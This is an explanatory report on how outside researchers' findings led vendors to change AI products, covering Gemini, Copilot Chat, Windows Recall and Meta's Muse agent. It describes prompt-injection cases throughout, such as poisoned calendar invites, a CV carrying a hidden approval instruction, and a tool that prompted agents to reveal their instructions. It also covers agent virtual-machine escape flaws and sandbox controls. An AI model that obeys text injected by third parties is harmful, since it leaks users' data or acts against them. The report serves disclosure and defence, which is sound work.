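# How outside security researchers have forced changes to AI products

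## How an outsider's finding becomes a product change

The companies that make or sell AI assistants, called vendors, test them before release. Outsiders test them too, usually without asking permission, and some of their findings lead vendors to change the product. An AI assistant uses a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, to answer a user or act for them. Many assistants are now agents, meaning they can use email, files or a web browser on the user's behalf.

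In February 2025 Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security firm SafeBreach told Google that its assistant, Gemini, would act on text that a stranger had put in a calendar invitation. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes their demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat, where one of them asked Gemini to summarise the week's events, after which the lights went out, the shutters rose and a boiler started. In June Google set out its defences in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Gemini would ask the user to confirm certain actions, strip suspicious links from its answers and show a notice when it had blocked something. Google thanked the three researchers by name in the post and, according to Expert Insights' *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar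 Invites*, also paid them. The researchers presented the work publicly in August.

### Who the outsiders are

An outside researcher is anyone who tests a product without working for its vendor. Some work at security firms, which sell related services and gain from the publicity. Others are academics, journalists, campaigners or customers who noticed something odd. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort testers by their distance from the vendor, from its own staff to paid contractors to people who have no contract with it, with grey areas in between. Embedded assessors, for example, fall in a grey area because they are outside organisations that an AI company admits under an agreement on what they may see and publish.

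In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that published separate attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026.

### Why assistants fail differently

Most of the attacks on assistants described below are prompt injections, in which an assistant wrongly treats text from a third party, such as an email or a web page, as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a company that uses a language model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it. The model may follow that instruction even though it is only part of the document under review.

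Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into an ordinary box on a web page and the database ran them. Developers largely ended SQL injection by writing queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database never runs what a visitor types. A language model has no such separation. It takes in the vendor's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and advises them to limit what an assistant can do once somebody has misled it. Gavish (2026), of Google, takes a similar view in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that this is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

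The damage an injection can do depends on what the assistant can access. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, taking in text that strangers control, and sending information out. An assistant that reads a user's email has the first two by design. Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, lists fourteen products in which people found this kind of leak between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Grok and Anthropic's Claude app. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took out. This stops the reported leak but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before, and researchers then look for other ways to get data out.

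Google's calendar fix followed this pattern. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* reported that a different team, at Miggo Security, had again used a calendar invitation against Gemini, this time to expose details of private meetings. Google confirmed the finding and fixed that vulnerability too.

Assistants are also inconsistent, so the same hostile text may work once and fail the next time. This makes it harder to prove a flaw or check a fix. Longpre and Appel want reports of bad outputs to include a measure of how often the output appears, which reports of ordinary software bugs rarely need. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648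 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, but even the lower rate is a concern because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

Flaws in an assistant include prompt injections, ordinary programming mistakes in the software around the model, and harmful answers, such as bad mental health advice, that the assistant gives without being attacked.

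### The path of a report

Security researchers had established ways of reporting flaws long before AI assistants existed. In the most common, coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between researchers and vendors. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix.

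A flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, went from discovery to public disclosure in about four months. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that one of the firm's researchers found in June 2025 that the assistant could leak secrets and source code from private projects. The researcher reported this through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. According to Nudge Security, GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August, and the technical details became public on 8 October.

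Before fixing a reported problem, the vendor has to decide whether it is real and how much it matters. Gavish explains that staff at Google reproduce each new attack, check whether they already know about it, classify it and assign it to someone. They can block a particular attack quickly by changing a configuration. Retraining the models that detect attacks takes longer, but the retrained models may also catch variants nobody has reported yet.

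Vendors and researchers often disagree at this stage. Google's Andy Wen told Wired that the calendar researchers had changed a default setting on who could add invitations. They replied that some of their 14 attacks had also worked through an email subject or a document title. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor would not fix the problem, saying it was not a security issue because an existing safety feature should deal with it. Tenable, a security company, also had trouble delivering that report. It first wrote to GitHub on 9 July 2025, learned that GitHub took reports only through a portal that Tenable said it could not use, and found another address on 6 August.

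If the vendor makes a fix, both sides then publish, and the finder normally gets public credit. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide for vendors on running this process. According to CPO Magazine's summary of the guide, *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, vendors should tell researchers how long they must keep quiet and what credit they can expect, and should avoid blanket secrecy agreements. They should also offer safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules.

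Some finders publish at once. If attackers could exploit the finding, this creates a zero-day, a flaw known before the vendor has a fix, and users are exposed until one arrives. The risk is smaller when the finding concerns something the vendor did on purpose. On 4 June 2026, Wired reported that Meta's AI app contained inactive code for recognising faces through Meta's smart glasses. Meta reportedly removed the code the next day (Dellinger, *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*, 2026). In early December 2026, a developer posted on a Chinese forum that Alibaba Cloud's official tool was sending AI agents prompts requesting details of the user's computer and the agents' own instructions. The company called this a measure against suspected abuse and said within days that it would stop sending such prompts (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting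 AI Agents*, 2026). In either case, a private report would have reached only the people responsible.

Flaws in language models often affect several vendors, which the usual path also fails to account for. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that many flaws carry over from one company's system to another's. They call for standard report forms, wider reporting programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a tool built partly for this last purpose. Its creators surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and wrote an open-source form that can send one report to several AI developers and coordinators. The form can also send reports to CERT/CC's system. *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from Carnegie Mellon University, explains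 that CERT/CC staff can look for the same weakness in other products.

### Catalogue entries, payments and invisible fixes

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, with an identifier and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) reproduces a 2026 entry for an insecure default setting that could disclose information. The flaw scores 6.5, or "medium". An attacker could exploit it over a network without an account, but only after the user did something first, and could read data but not alter it. The entry also says that an official fix existed and that Microsoft had seen no exploitation. The Copilot Chat leak of 2025 scored higher, at 9.6, but scores measure what a flaw would allow, so a high score isn't evidence that anyone was harmed.

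Many vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Google's covers AI attacks, and the company invites some researchers to test features before release. Longpre and Appel complain that companies often restrict these programmes to security flaws, which excludes problems such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

Fixes to installed software arrive as updates that users can see, but much of an AI assistant runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change it overnight without telling anyone. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes such a case from November 2026. Check Point, a security company, found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to protect sensitive data. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its servers after a private report, and the public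 knows about the case because Check Point published its findings.

Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed a CVE for a flaw in an online service only if customers or others had to act, so for years the catalogue left out flaws that vendors could fix on their own. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would start listing critical flaws it had already fixed on its own servers. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes the resulting notices, which tell users that they don't need to do anything. Microsoft's promise doesn't cover less severe flaws or bind other vendors, so an assistant with no CVE entries may still have had serious flaws that its vendor fixed quietly.

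### A scale of vendor responses

Vendors' responses run from nothing at all to the end of the product. The order below follows roughly how much the vendor gives up.

| Response | What the vendor does |
|---|---|
| No change | Rejects the report, or accepts it and leaves the product alone |
| Warning added | Tells users about the risk and leaves the product's behaviour as it was |
| Patch | Closes the reported flaw and leaves the design as it was |
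| Changed default | Keeps the feature but starts it in a safer setting, such as off |
| Redesign | Alters permissions, data storage or structure, or several defaults together, to remove or limit a whole class of flaws |
| Feature suspended | Switches off one function, for a time or for good, while the rest keeps running |
| Launch delayed | Holds back a product or feature past its planned date |
| Product withdrawn | Takes the product, or a separately launched AI feature, away from users altogether |

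GitHub's responses to two Copilot Chat leaks show the difference between a patch and a larger change. Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, describes a leak through images that the assistant displayed, which GitHub patched by blocking images from untrusted domains. The leak that Legit Security reported a year later ran through GitHub's own infrastructure, where blocking untrusted domains is not much help. GitHub then stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images at all, which counts as suspending a feature. Meta also suspended a feature in October 2026. Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, reported that the company suspended chat sharing in Muse, its personal agent, after researchers opened 6,800 shared conversations. The best-known delayed launch is Microsoft's Windows Recall, which records what is on a user's screen.

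Feature withdrawals are harder to credit to researchers. Meta pulled an Instagram AI feature in July 2026, but Lacsina attributes the removal to criticism spreading on social media (*Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*).

Responses further down the table don't necessarily make users safer, since a good patch can protect more people than a week-long suspension. One finding can also produce several responses. Google answered the calendar researchers with notices to users, which are warnings, and with confirmation steps, which are closer to a redesign because they limit what any injected text can make Gemini do.

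### Judging whether the outsider caused the change

A vendor may change a product after a finding and still have planned the change all along. Four questions help to tell:

1. Did the change follow the finding closely?
2. Does the change address that particular finding?
3. Did the vendor say that the finding led to it?
4. Were regulators, customers or staff pressing for the same thing?

Under coordinated disclosure, the fix normally comes before publication, so a timeline has to start at the private report. GitHub repaired Copilot Chat in August 2025, but the details came out in October, so someone who knew only the publication date might think GitHub had acted unprompted. A close match between finding and fix is better evidence than timing, since a company rarely turns off something as specific as image display in a chat window without a reason. General promises to strengthen security are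 weak evidence because they match almost any finding. A vendor's own statement is useful but not neutral, because thanking researchers is easy and encourages more reports, while admitting that a journalist forced the company to back down is embarrassing.

The Gemini case meets these tests well but not perfectly. The confirmation steps fit the finding, and Google credited the researchers, but the timing is less clear. Tom's Hardware, in *Google's AI could be tricked into enabling spam*, noted that nobody outside Google could tell when between February and June the defences had arrived. Wen's word for the effect of the research was "accelerated", which suggests that Google had already started some of this work. Another researcher, Johann Rehberger, had also shown one of the underlying techniques against Gemini a year before. The three researchers probably got users protection sooner, but it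 is unclear whether Google would eventually have done the same without them.

Alibaba Cloud's reversal is easier to attribute because the company answered the specific complaint within days, though it is unclear whether the change is complete. It is much harder to tell why Google decided in November 2026 to let people keep their search history while opting out of its use for AI training. Smalley (2026) reports in *Google to stop blocking search history* that users and advocates had objected since the summer and that a law firm had announced an investigation in August. Google gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the objections or the investigation influenced its decision.

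The kind of evidence determines how many of the four questions can be answered. A full history of one product, such as Recall or Muse, can cover all of them, but people write such histories about the dramatic cases. Disclosure records are more numerous and usually dated, so they are good evidence of timing and of whether the fix matched the flaw, but they omit whatever nobody reported or published. Tests by journalists and consumer groups find harmful answers that security programmes ignore, and repeating a test can show whether the product improved, though seldom why. Estimating what vendors would have done anyway requires comparing products that faced public pressure with similar products that did not, and few studies attempt this. Surveys of company rules show what a vendor has promised to accept from researchers, which may differ from how it treats those researchers. Agreements with embedded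 assessors can give them access to systems that no outsider could otherwise test, but the vendor helps write the terms.

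## Windows Recall: a launch delayed and a feature rebuilt

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, Windows machines with a chip for running AI models on the device. Recall would take a screenshot every few seconds, read the text in it and make all of it searchable, so that users could find a half-remembered web page or document by describing it. Microsoft advertised this as a "photographic memory" and planned to ship it on 18 June. The weakness lay in where Recall kept its record and which programs could read it, so researchers could attack it without prompt injection.

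### What researchers found in the first version

Few people outside Microsoft had tried Recall before the announcement. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm that follows the company, attributes this to Microsoft's wish for a launch-day surprise. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, then got hold of the software and ran it on a PC without the special chip. His main post was online by 1 June, when Willison (2024) pointed readers to it in *1st June 2024*.

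Beaumont reported in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that Recall stored the text it read as plain text in a database in the user's own folder. Any program the user ran could open the database without administrator rights, and Beaumont said he could also open it from a second account on the same machine. Several days of activity took up about 90 kilobytes, so an intruder could copy months of it in seconds. He tried this on his own data with an infostealer, a common kind of malware that collects saved passwords and sends them to criminals. Microsoft's security software recognised the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the infostealer had already taken the Recall data.

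Microsoft had described the record as encrypted, which was true in a limited sense. According to Packet Storm's *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasnt Earned*, a copy of an Ars Technica article, the first version relied on the encryption that Windows applies to the whole disk. This protects the data on a stolen laptop, but once the owner signs in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malware.

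Beaumont also objected to what Recall recorded. In a thread, he quoted Microsoft's FAQ, which warned that Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers. Users could tell Recall to ignore a website, but Beaumont found that this worked only in Microsoft's Edge browser, and that Recall recorded private windows in Firefox and Tor Browser. Deleted and disappearing messages stayed in the database. Privacy specialists told him they worried about people living with an abusive partner. Microsoft called the feature optional, but it was on unless the buyer clicked through the set-up options to disable it.

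He asked Microsoft to withdraw Recall, rework it and release it later, and he held back technical details to give the company time. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, did not wait. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, in 2024 he released TotalRecall, a tool that showed how to extract Recall's unencrypted data. Recall had not yet shipped, so hardly anyone had a database that could be stolen.

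### From changed default to delayed launch

Microsoft announced the first changes on 7 June in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Turning it on would require Windows Hello, the Windows system for signing in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and users would have to prove they were present before opening or searching the record. Windows would decrypt the screenshots, which Microsoft calls snapshots, only when the user signed in with Windows Hello. Microsoft had also encrypted the search database. The company repeated that nobody else on the machine, including administrators, could access a user's snapshots, but did not mention that Beaumont disputed this.

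At that point Microsoft still planned to ship Recall on 18 June. On 13 June it updated the post to say that Recall would miss the launch and go first, "in the coming weeks", to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows.

The delay, first expected to last weeks, lasted five months. Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall feature for Copilot PCs wont start public testing* quotes a later notice that moved the Insider test to October. Microsoft missed that date too. It released the first preview on 22 November, announcing it in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). On 6 December it opened the preview to Insiders whose Copilot+ PCs had AMD or Intel processors and, according to *Previewing more Copilot experiences with Windows Insiders in the Dev Channel* (2024), extended it to the European Economic Area.

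Microsoft made Recall generally available on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, about ten months late. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch Microsofts Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) puts the share of Windows 11 PCs that can run it at under 10%.

### The two designs compared

Microsoft described the rebuilt version in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* on 27 September 2024. The main addition to the June changes was an enclave, an area of memory that Windows isolates from the rest of the system so that even an administrator cannot read it. Recall now encrypts each snapshot with a separate key, and it searches and decrypts snapshots in the enclave. The keys depend on a security chip in the PC and on the user's Windows Hello identity. After the user signs in, the enclave releases only what they asked for, and the permission expires after a time.

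| | First design, May 2024 | Rebuilt design, September 2024 | Published finding behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On, unless the user disabled it at set-up | Off, until the user turns it on | Beaumont's complaint that "optional" meant on by default |
| Sign-in check | The ordinary Windows sign-in | Windows Hello to open the record, search it or change settings | Beaumont's finding that other programs and accounts could read the record |
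| Encryption | Whole-disk encryption, with the text readable once the owner signed in | Separate encryption of snapshots and search index, with protected keys | Beaumont's and Hagenah's main finding |
| Where processing happens | On the PC, with the results in the user's own folder | On the PC, inside the enclave | The same finding |
| Sensitive content | No filter for passwords or account numbers | Filter for passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers, on by default | Microsoft's own FAQ, which Beaumont publicised |
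| Removal | Controls to disable, pause and delete, but no removal option in Microsoft's June list | Full removal through Windows settings | None, though critics wanted it |

The rows on sign-in, encryption and processing all deal with the open database. Microsoft could have encrypted only that file, as its first announcement came close to doing, but attackers would probably then have used malware to look for the key. Moving the keys and the searching into the enclave protects against a whole class of attacks on stored data. David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows security, told Windows Central (2024) that anything sensitive was now always encrypted and the keys "fully protected". Before release, Microsoft also had its own attack team test the design for months and hired an outside security company, which it did not name, to review it.

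The filter is the least reliable of the changes. Microsoft promised only that it "helps reduce" how often Recall stores passwords and similar details, and that caution was justified. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025) notes that testers caught Recall saving credit card numbers in December 2024, and cites a later finding by The Register, a technology news site, that the filter failed "in many cases". The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* gives examples from August 2025, when Recall on a Copilot+ laptop left out a bank account's number and the fields for adding a card on Microsoft's own shopping site, but saved the same account's balance and deposits. Because the filter has to recognise private information from the look of a screen, it will always miss some things. Users who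 rely on it may leave Recall running when they would otherwise have paused it.

The rebuilt Recall did not really address Beaumont's finding about people who message a Recall user. The user can exclude a messaging app, delete snapshots or limit how long Windows keeps them, but these controls don't help the sender, who may have set a message to disappear and doesn't know that the recipient's PC has kept a picture of it. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* notes that the messaging app Signal, the Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard have all added features that stop Recall from capturing them.

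### How much of this the researchers caused

Timing, one of the four questions for judging cause, supports the researchers' claim well. Microsoft made Recall opt-in within a week of Beaumont's post, and took it out of the launch six days later. But the company may have started discussing changes earlier. The Verge Today's *Microsoft windows recall ai screenshots security privacy issues*, a copy of an article from 3 June, reported that Microsoft was already considering a change to the set-up process. Beaumont also described an "overwhelmingly negative reaction" to Recall before he published his tests.

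The changes differ more clearly in how well they match the researchers' findings. Microsoft encrypted the search database within days of outsiders demonstrating that any program could read it, and it is hard to think of another reason for doing so at that moment. The opt-in setting matches Beaumont's complaint, but anyone who disliked the idea of a PC that photographs its own screen would have wanted it too, even without a technical finding. The missed launch doesn't match any particular flaw. Microsoft had said on 7 June that its changes would be in place by the 18th, and it has never publicly explained why it changed its mind over the next six days.

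Microsoft did not credit the researchers in its statements. In June it attributed the changes to "a clear signal" under a heading about customer feedback, and it mentioned neither Beaumont nor Hagenah in that post or the September one. The omission is weak evidence that they had no influence, since Beaumont had just accused the company of misleading the BBC, which gave it a reason not to credit him.

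Press accounts don't settle what prompted the postponement. iTnews mentions only Hagenah when explaining it. GeekWire presents the June 2024 retreat as a response to criticisms that include a University of Pennsylvania warning, but that warning came ten months later, in April 2025.

Microsoft was also under pressure from others in June 2024. A report carried by SATHEE, an Indian education site, mentioned the delay alongside the recent testimony to Congress by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about a "cascade of security failures". Microsoft had pledged to put security ahead of new AI features and had tied executives' pay to security goals. Slashdot's *Is the New 'Recall' Feature in Windows a Security and Privacy Nightmare?* covers the alarm among privacy advocates and a regulatory inquiry in Britain. Any of these pressures could have made executives nervous about shipping Recall on 18 June,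 and the update of 13 June refers to the security pledge.

However, Microsoft had already pledged on 3 May to make security its top priority, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff by email to choose security whenever it conflicted with something else. Less than three weeks later, the company announced Recall, which was on by default and kept its record in a readable file. The general commitment had not been enough to catch the problem, and Congress was concerned with Microsoft's record as a whole. Beaumont quoted Nadella's email at the end of his post and wrote that people would now find out whether Nadella had meant it.

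Most plausibly, researchers supplied the facts, while Congress, regulators and customers pressed Microsoft to act on them. The researchers very probably led Microsoft to protect the database. Public anger might well have produced the opt-in setting without them, though perhaps later. Because of the timing of Smith's testimony, it is impossible to tell from public evidence which pressure contributed most to the delay.

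### The dispute over the rebuilt version

Some experts remained unconvinced by the new design. In an April 2025 warning quoted by GeekWire, the University of Pennsylvania's security office said Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable" challenges for security, legality and privacy, and urged administrators to disable it.

CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) reports a more specific challenge from Hagenah, whom it identifies as executive director at SIX Group, a financial infrastructure company in Zurich. He claimed that malware running under the user's own account could still copy everything Recall had captured. He had no complaint about the encryption and called the enclave "rock solid", but he said that when the user opens Recall, the enclave passes readable screenshots and text to a much less well protected program that displays them. Malware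 already on the machine can take the material at that point.

This time Hagenah told Microsoft first. According to iTnews, he sent a full report on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April, saying the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". Hagenah then published a second tool. According to The BL:UF, Beaumont confirmed the finding and noted that the tool set off no antivirus alerts. Beaumont's own infostealer test in 2024 had triggered an alert, but too late to help.

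Microsoft's case rests on the fact that Windows programs generally run with the rights of the signed-in user who starts them, so a program that reads what the user is entitled to read has not broken through any barrier. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, the company thanked Hagenah and said that what he had shown was not "a bypass of a security boundary or unauthorized access to data". It added that the time limit on each authorisation restricts what a malicious program can get. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* argues that Recall protects data as Microsoft always said it did. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* points out that a complete fix would probably mean rebuilding the foundations of Windows.

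The September 2024 document partly supports Microsoft. It classes the display program as "untrusted", explains that Recall has to release information when the user asks for it, and says the aim is to reduce the chance of theft outside normal use. A close reader would have known that readable data leaves the enclave.

Hagenah can cite the same document to support his case. Microsoft wrote there that expiring authorisation "restricts attempts by latent malware" to "ride along" when a user signs in. Hagenah says his tool waits for the user to sign in, or prompts the user to do so, and "silently rides along". He also says that access can continue long after the user has stopped using Recall. If so, the time limit has little effect. Microsoft ends the document by promising privacy "against even the most sophisticated attacks", but malware running in an ordinary user account is among the most common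 kinds of attack.

Microsoft has the better argument on the narrow question, because "restricts" is a weaker word than "prevents" and the company had disclosed where the protected area ended. But the dispute is about malware on the PC of someone who has already signed in, the same threat Beaumont used to discredit the first version. The redesign did less to counter that threat than most customers would have understood from the announcements. An infostealer could once take the whole record at any time, and according to Hagenah it can now do so once the user next opens Recall. That is still an improvement, particularly for people who seldom open Recall, and those who never turn it on have no record to steal.

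Two of Hagenah's lesser findings are harder for Microsoft to explain. He says that without any Windows Hello sign-in, a program can obtain the most recent snapshots and some information about the database, and can delete the entire record. The September document says snapshots "are available only after you authenticate", so the first claim, if right, contradicts the design as well as people's expectations of it. Microsoft's quoted statement doesn't address either claim.

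Nobody has publicly documented a theft of Recall data by criminals. GeekWire wrote in April 2026 that malicious hackers had already produced code to copy Recall's screenshots, but did not name any malware or victims.

### An alternative without continuous capture

In October 2026 the site Windows Latest found an unlisted Microsoft app that does some of what Recall does. The app is codenamed Project Pantheon, and Microsoft tested it as Context Vault. *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes it as a place where users can save web pages, files, screenshots, audio and video they choose, then search them with AI. According to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*, the app takes no automatic screenshots and users would have to install it from the Microsoft Store. Microsoft has not announced the app, and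 WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reports that it has no launch date.

Having users save items manually would address the oldest objection to Recall, that it records things they never chose to keep. TechRadar interprets the app as Microsoft's attempt to win over people who hate Recall, but Huculak found no confirmed connection between the two projects and no evidence that one will replace the other.

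Microsoft's known plans for Recall offer only slight support for a link. The press reported in January 2026 that the company was rethinking the feature and might develop it further under another name. Hagenah submitted his second finding more than a month after those reports, so it cannot have prompted the rethink. Windows Central attributes the review to a backlash over security, but Huculak's sources said that Recall had failed to deliver the experience Microsoft intended, which could mean that few people found it useful.

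Pantheon also has a commercial explanation. The tested version can use AI models in the cloud and doesn't need the special chip, so it could run on most of the Windows 11 PCs that cannot run Recall. It also no longer processes data entirely on the user's own machine, a feature of the first Recall that even Beaumont had praised, and it could let other companies' AI tools read what the user has saved. Microsoft has considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has not confirmed any of them for a public release. It would be surprising to leave these protections undecided if Pantheon were mainly a response to the security criticism.

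## Meta Muse: repeated changes in the weeks after launch

Meta's personal agent, Muse, was already popular when outsiders published their first findings, whereas researchers had analysed Recall before Microsoft released it. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.5 million downloads in the first 13 days. Over the following month, Meta patched the Mac app, strengthened a safety warning and switched off a sharing feature, each time after an outsider had found a flaw. Meta's own engineers had found serious flaws before the launch, so the case also allows a rough comparison of what insiders and outsiders find.

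### What Muse can reach, and how Meta isolates it

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that sends email, books travel, fills in forms, shops and negotiates for its user, and keeps working after the user closes the app. SiliconANGLE lists email, calendars and financial, health and smart-home apps among the services Muse connects to. On 17 September Meta added a Mac app that, with permission, can also read the user's files, messages and notes. Muse therefore has all three abilities that Willison considers dangerous in combination.

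Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers. The virtual machine holds the user's data, and the software that runs it should stop the agent from reaching other users' machines or Meta's internal systems. Passwords and access tokens sit in a separate store that the agent cannot read. A second program, Sentinel, controls what leaves the machine. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sentinel adds any necessary token only as the request goes out. The agent never holds the token, so an attacker who misleads the agent can't make it reveal the token.

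This is close to what David C recommends, since it limits the damage a misled assistant can do. But it still relies on users to judge the requests Sentinel passes to them. Meta executives acknowledged to Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Users can reduce the number of decisions by giving Muse narrower access, such as letting it read email but not send it, or by granting permission for a single task.

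None of this keeps the data from Meta itself. For later in 2026, the company promised a "Confidential VM" that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds.

### The flaws Meta found before launch

On 27 August, twelve days before the launch, Meta began what its executives later called a "service hardening push". *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes the push, based on internal posts, security documents and an unnamed source at Meta. Engineers had found several flaws, including some that could let an agent escape from its virtual machine into the host computer. At least one could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive internal databases. The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it.

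The teams fixed individual flaws, reduced the number of Meta systems that agents could reach, and restricted the network addresses that the agents' host machines could contact. The individual fixes count as patches on the scale of vendor responses, but the other two changes are closer to a redesign because they limit what an agent can do after any escape, including one that nobody has found yet.

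Meta launched Muse on 8 September anyway. In an internal post ten days later, three executives wrote that the push had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after the public started using Muse.

Koebler's source described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. The executives' post supports the claim that the work was hurried, but the judgement that the protections were inadequate comes from one anonymous person. Koebler notes that a late security push is not necessarily unusual before a big launch. A Meta spokesperson told him the company was "proud of the work we've done to make it safe, secure and private".

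### Wardle's flaw in the Mac app

Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher and former US National Security Agency employee, published the first of the three outside findings on 21 September, four days after the Mac app launched. He showed that malware already running on a Mac could take over the owner's Muse account without special permission from the operating system, and could also capture what the owner dictated. In his demonstration, he used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and make it scan for Bluetooth devices. He advised, "Please don't install," according to Malwarebytes' *Meta's Muse AI assistant has a zero-day* (2026).

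Malware on a Mac is harmful even without Muse, but hijacking the agent can make the owner's data easier to reach. Malwarebytes, a security company, points out that an ordinary infostealer has to search for passwords, documents and chat histories separately, whereas a hijacked agent gives access to many of these through one session that is already signed in. Meta's cloud defences still worked as designed, but they offered little protection against an intruder who could give Muse orders as its owner.

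Meta patched the flaw within a day by removing the setting responsible, and Wardle confirmed the fix on Tuesday. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs stressed that the flaw only let a program already on the Mac gain more privileges, and did not let anyone break in remotely. Malwarebytes agreed on this point. Wardle replied that a remote attacker can get the necessary foothold by tricking someone into running a harmful command.

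Microsoft relied on much the same distinction when it rejected Hagenah's second report about Recall. Meta made the argument too but fixed the flaw anyway, perhaps because its fix was easier. Meta only had to remove one setting from an app, while fully addressing Hagenah's report would probably have required Microsoft to rebuild parts of Windows.

Wardle almost certainly caused this change. Meta acted within a day, removed the exact setting he had exposed and discussed his finding in public. Without him, the company probably would not have rushed out a fix that day, though someone at Meta might have noticed the setting eventually.

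### A private report about users' virtual machines

The second finding became public on Friday 25 September, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that an outside researcher had used Meta's bug bounty to report a flaw in Muse. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) summarises the story, which drew on a leaked internal Meta incident report. The flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. The worst of the pre-launch flaws, by contrast, could have exposed Meta's own databases.

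Meta at first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. Reuters' word "initially" suggests that Meta later changed the rating, but Reuters does not say whether the new one was higher or lower. It also does not say when the researcher reported the flaw. Muse had been public for 17 days when The Information's story came out, so unless the researcher had early access, Meta had known about the flaw for less than three weeks.

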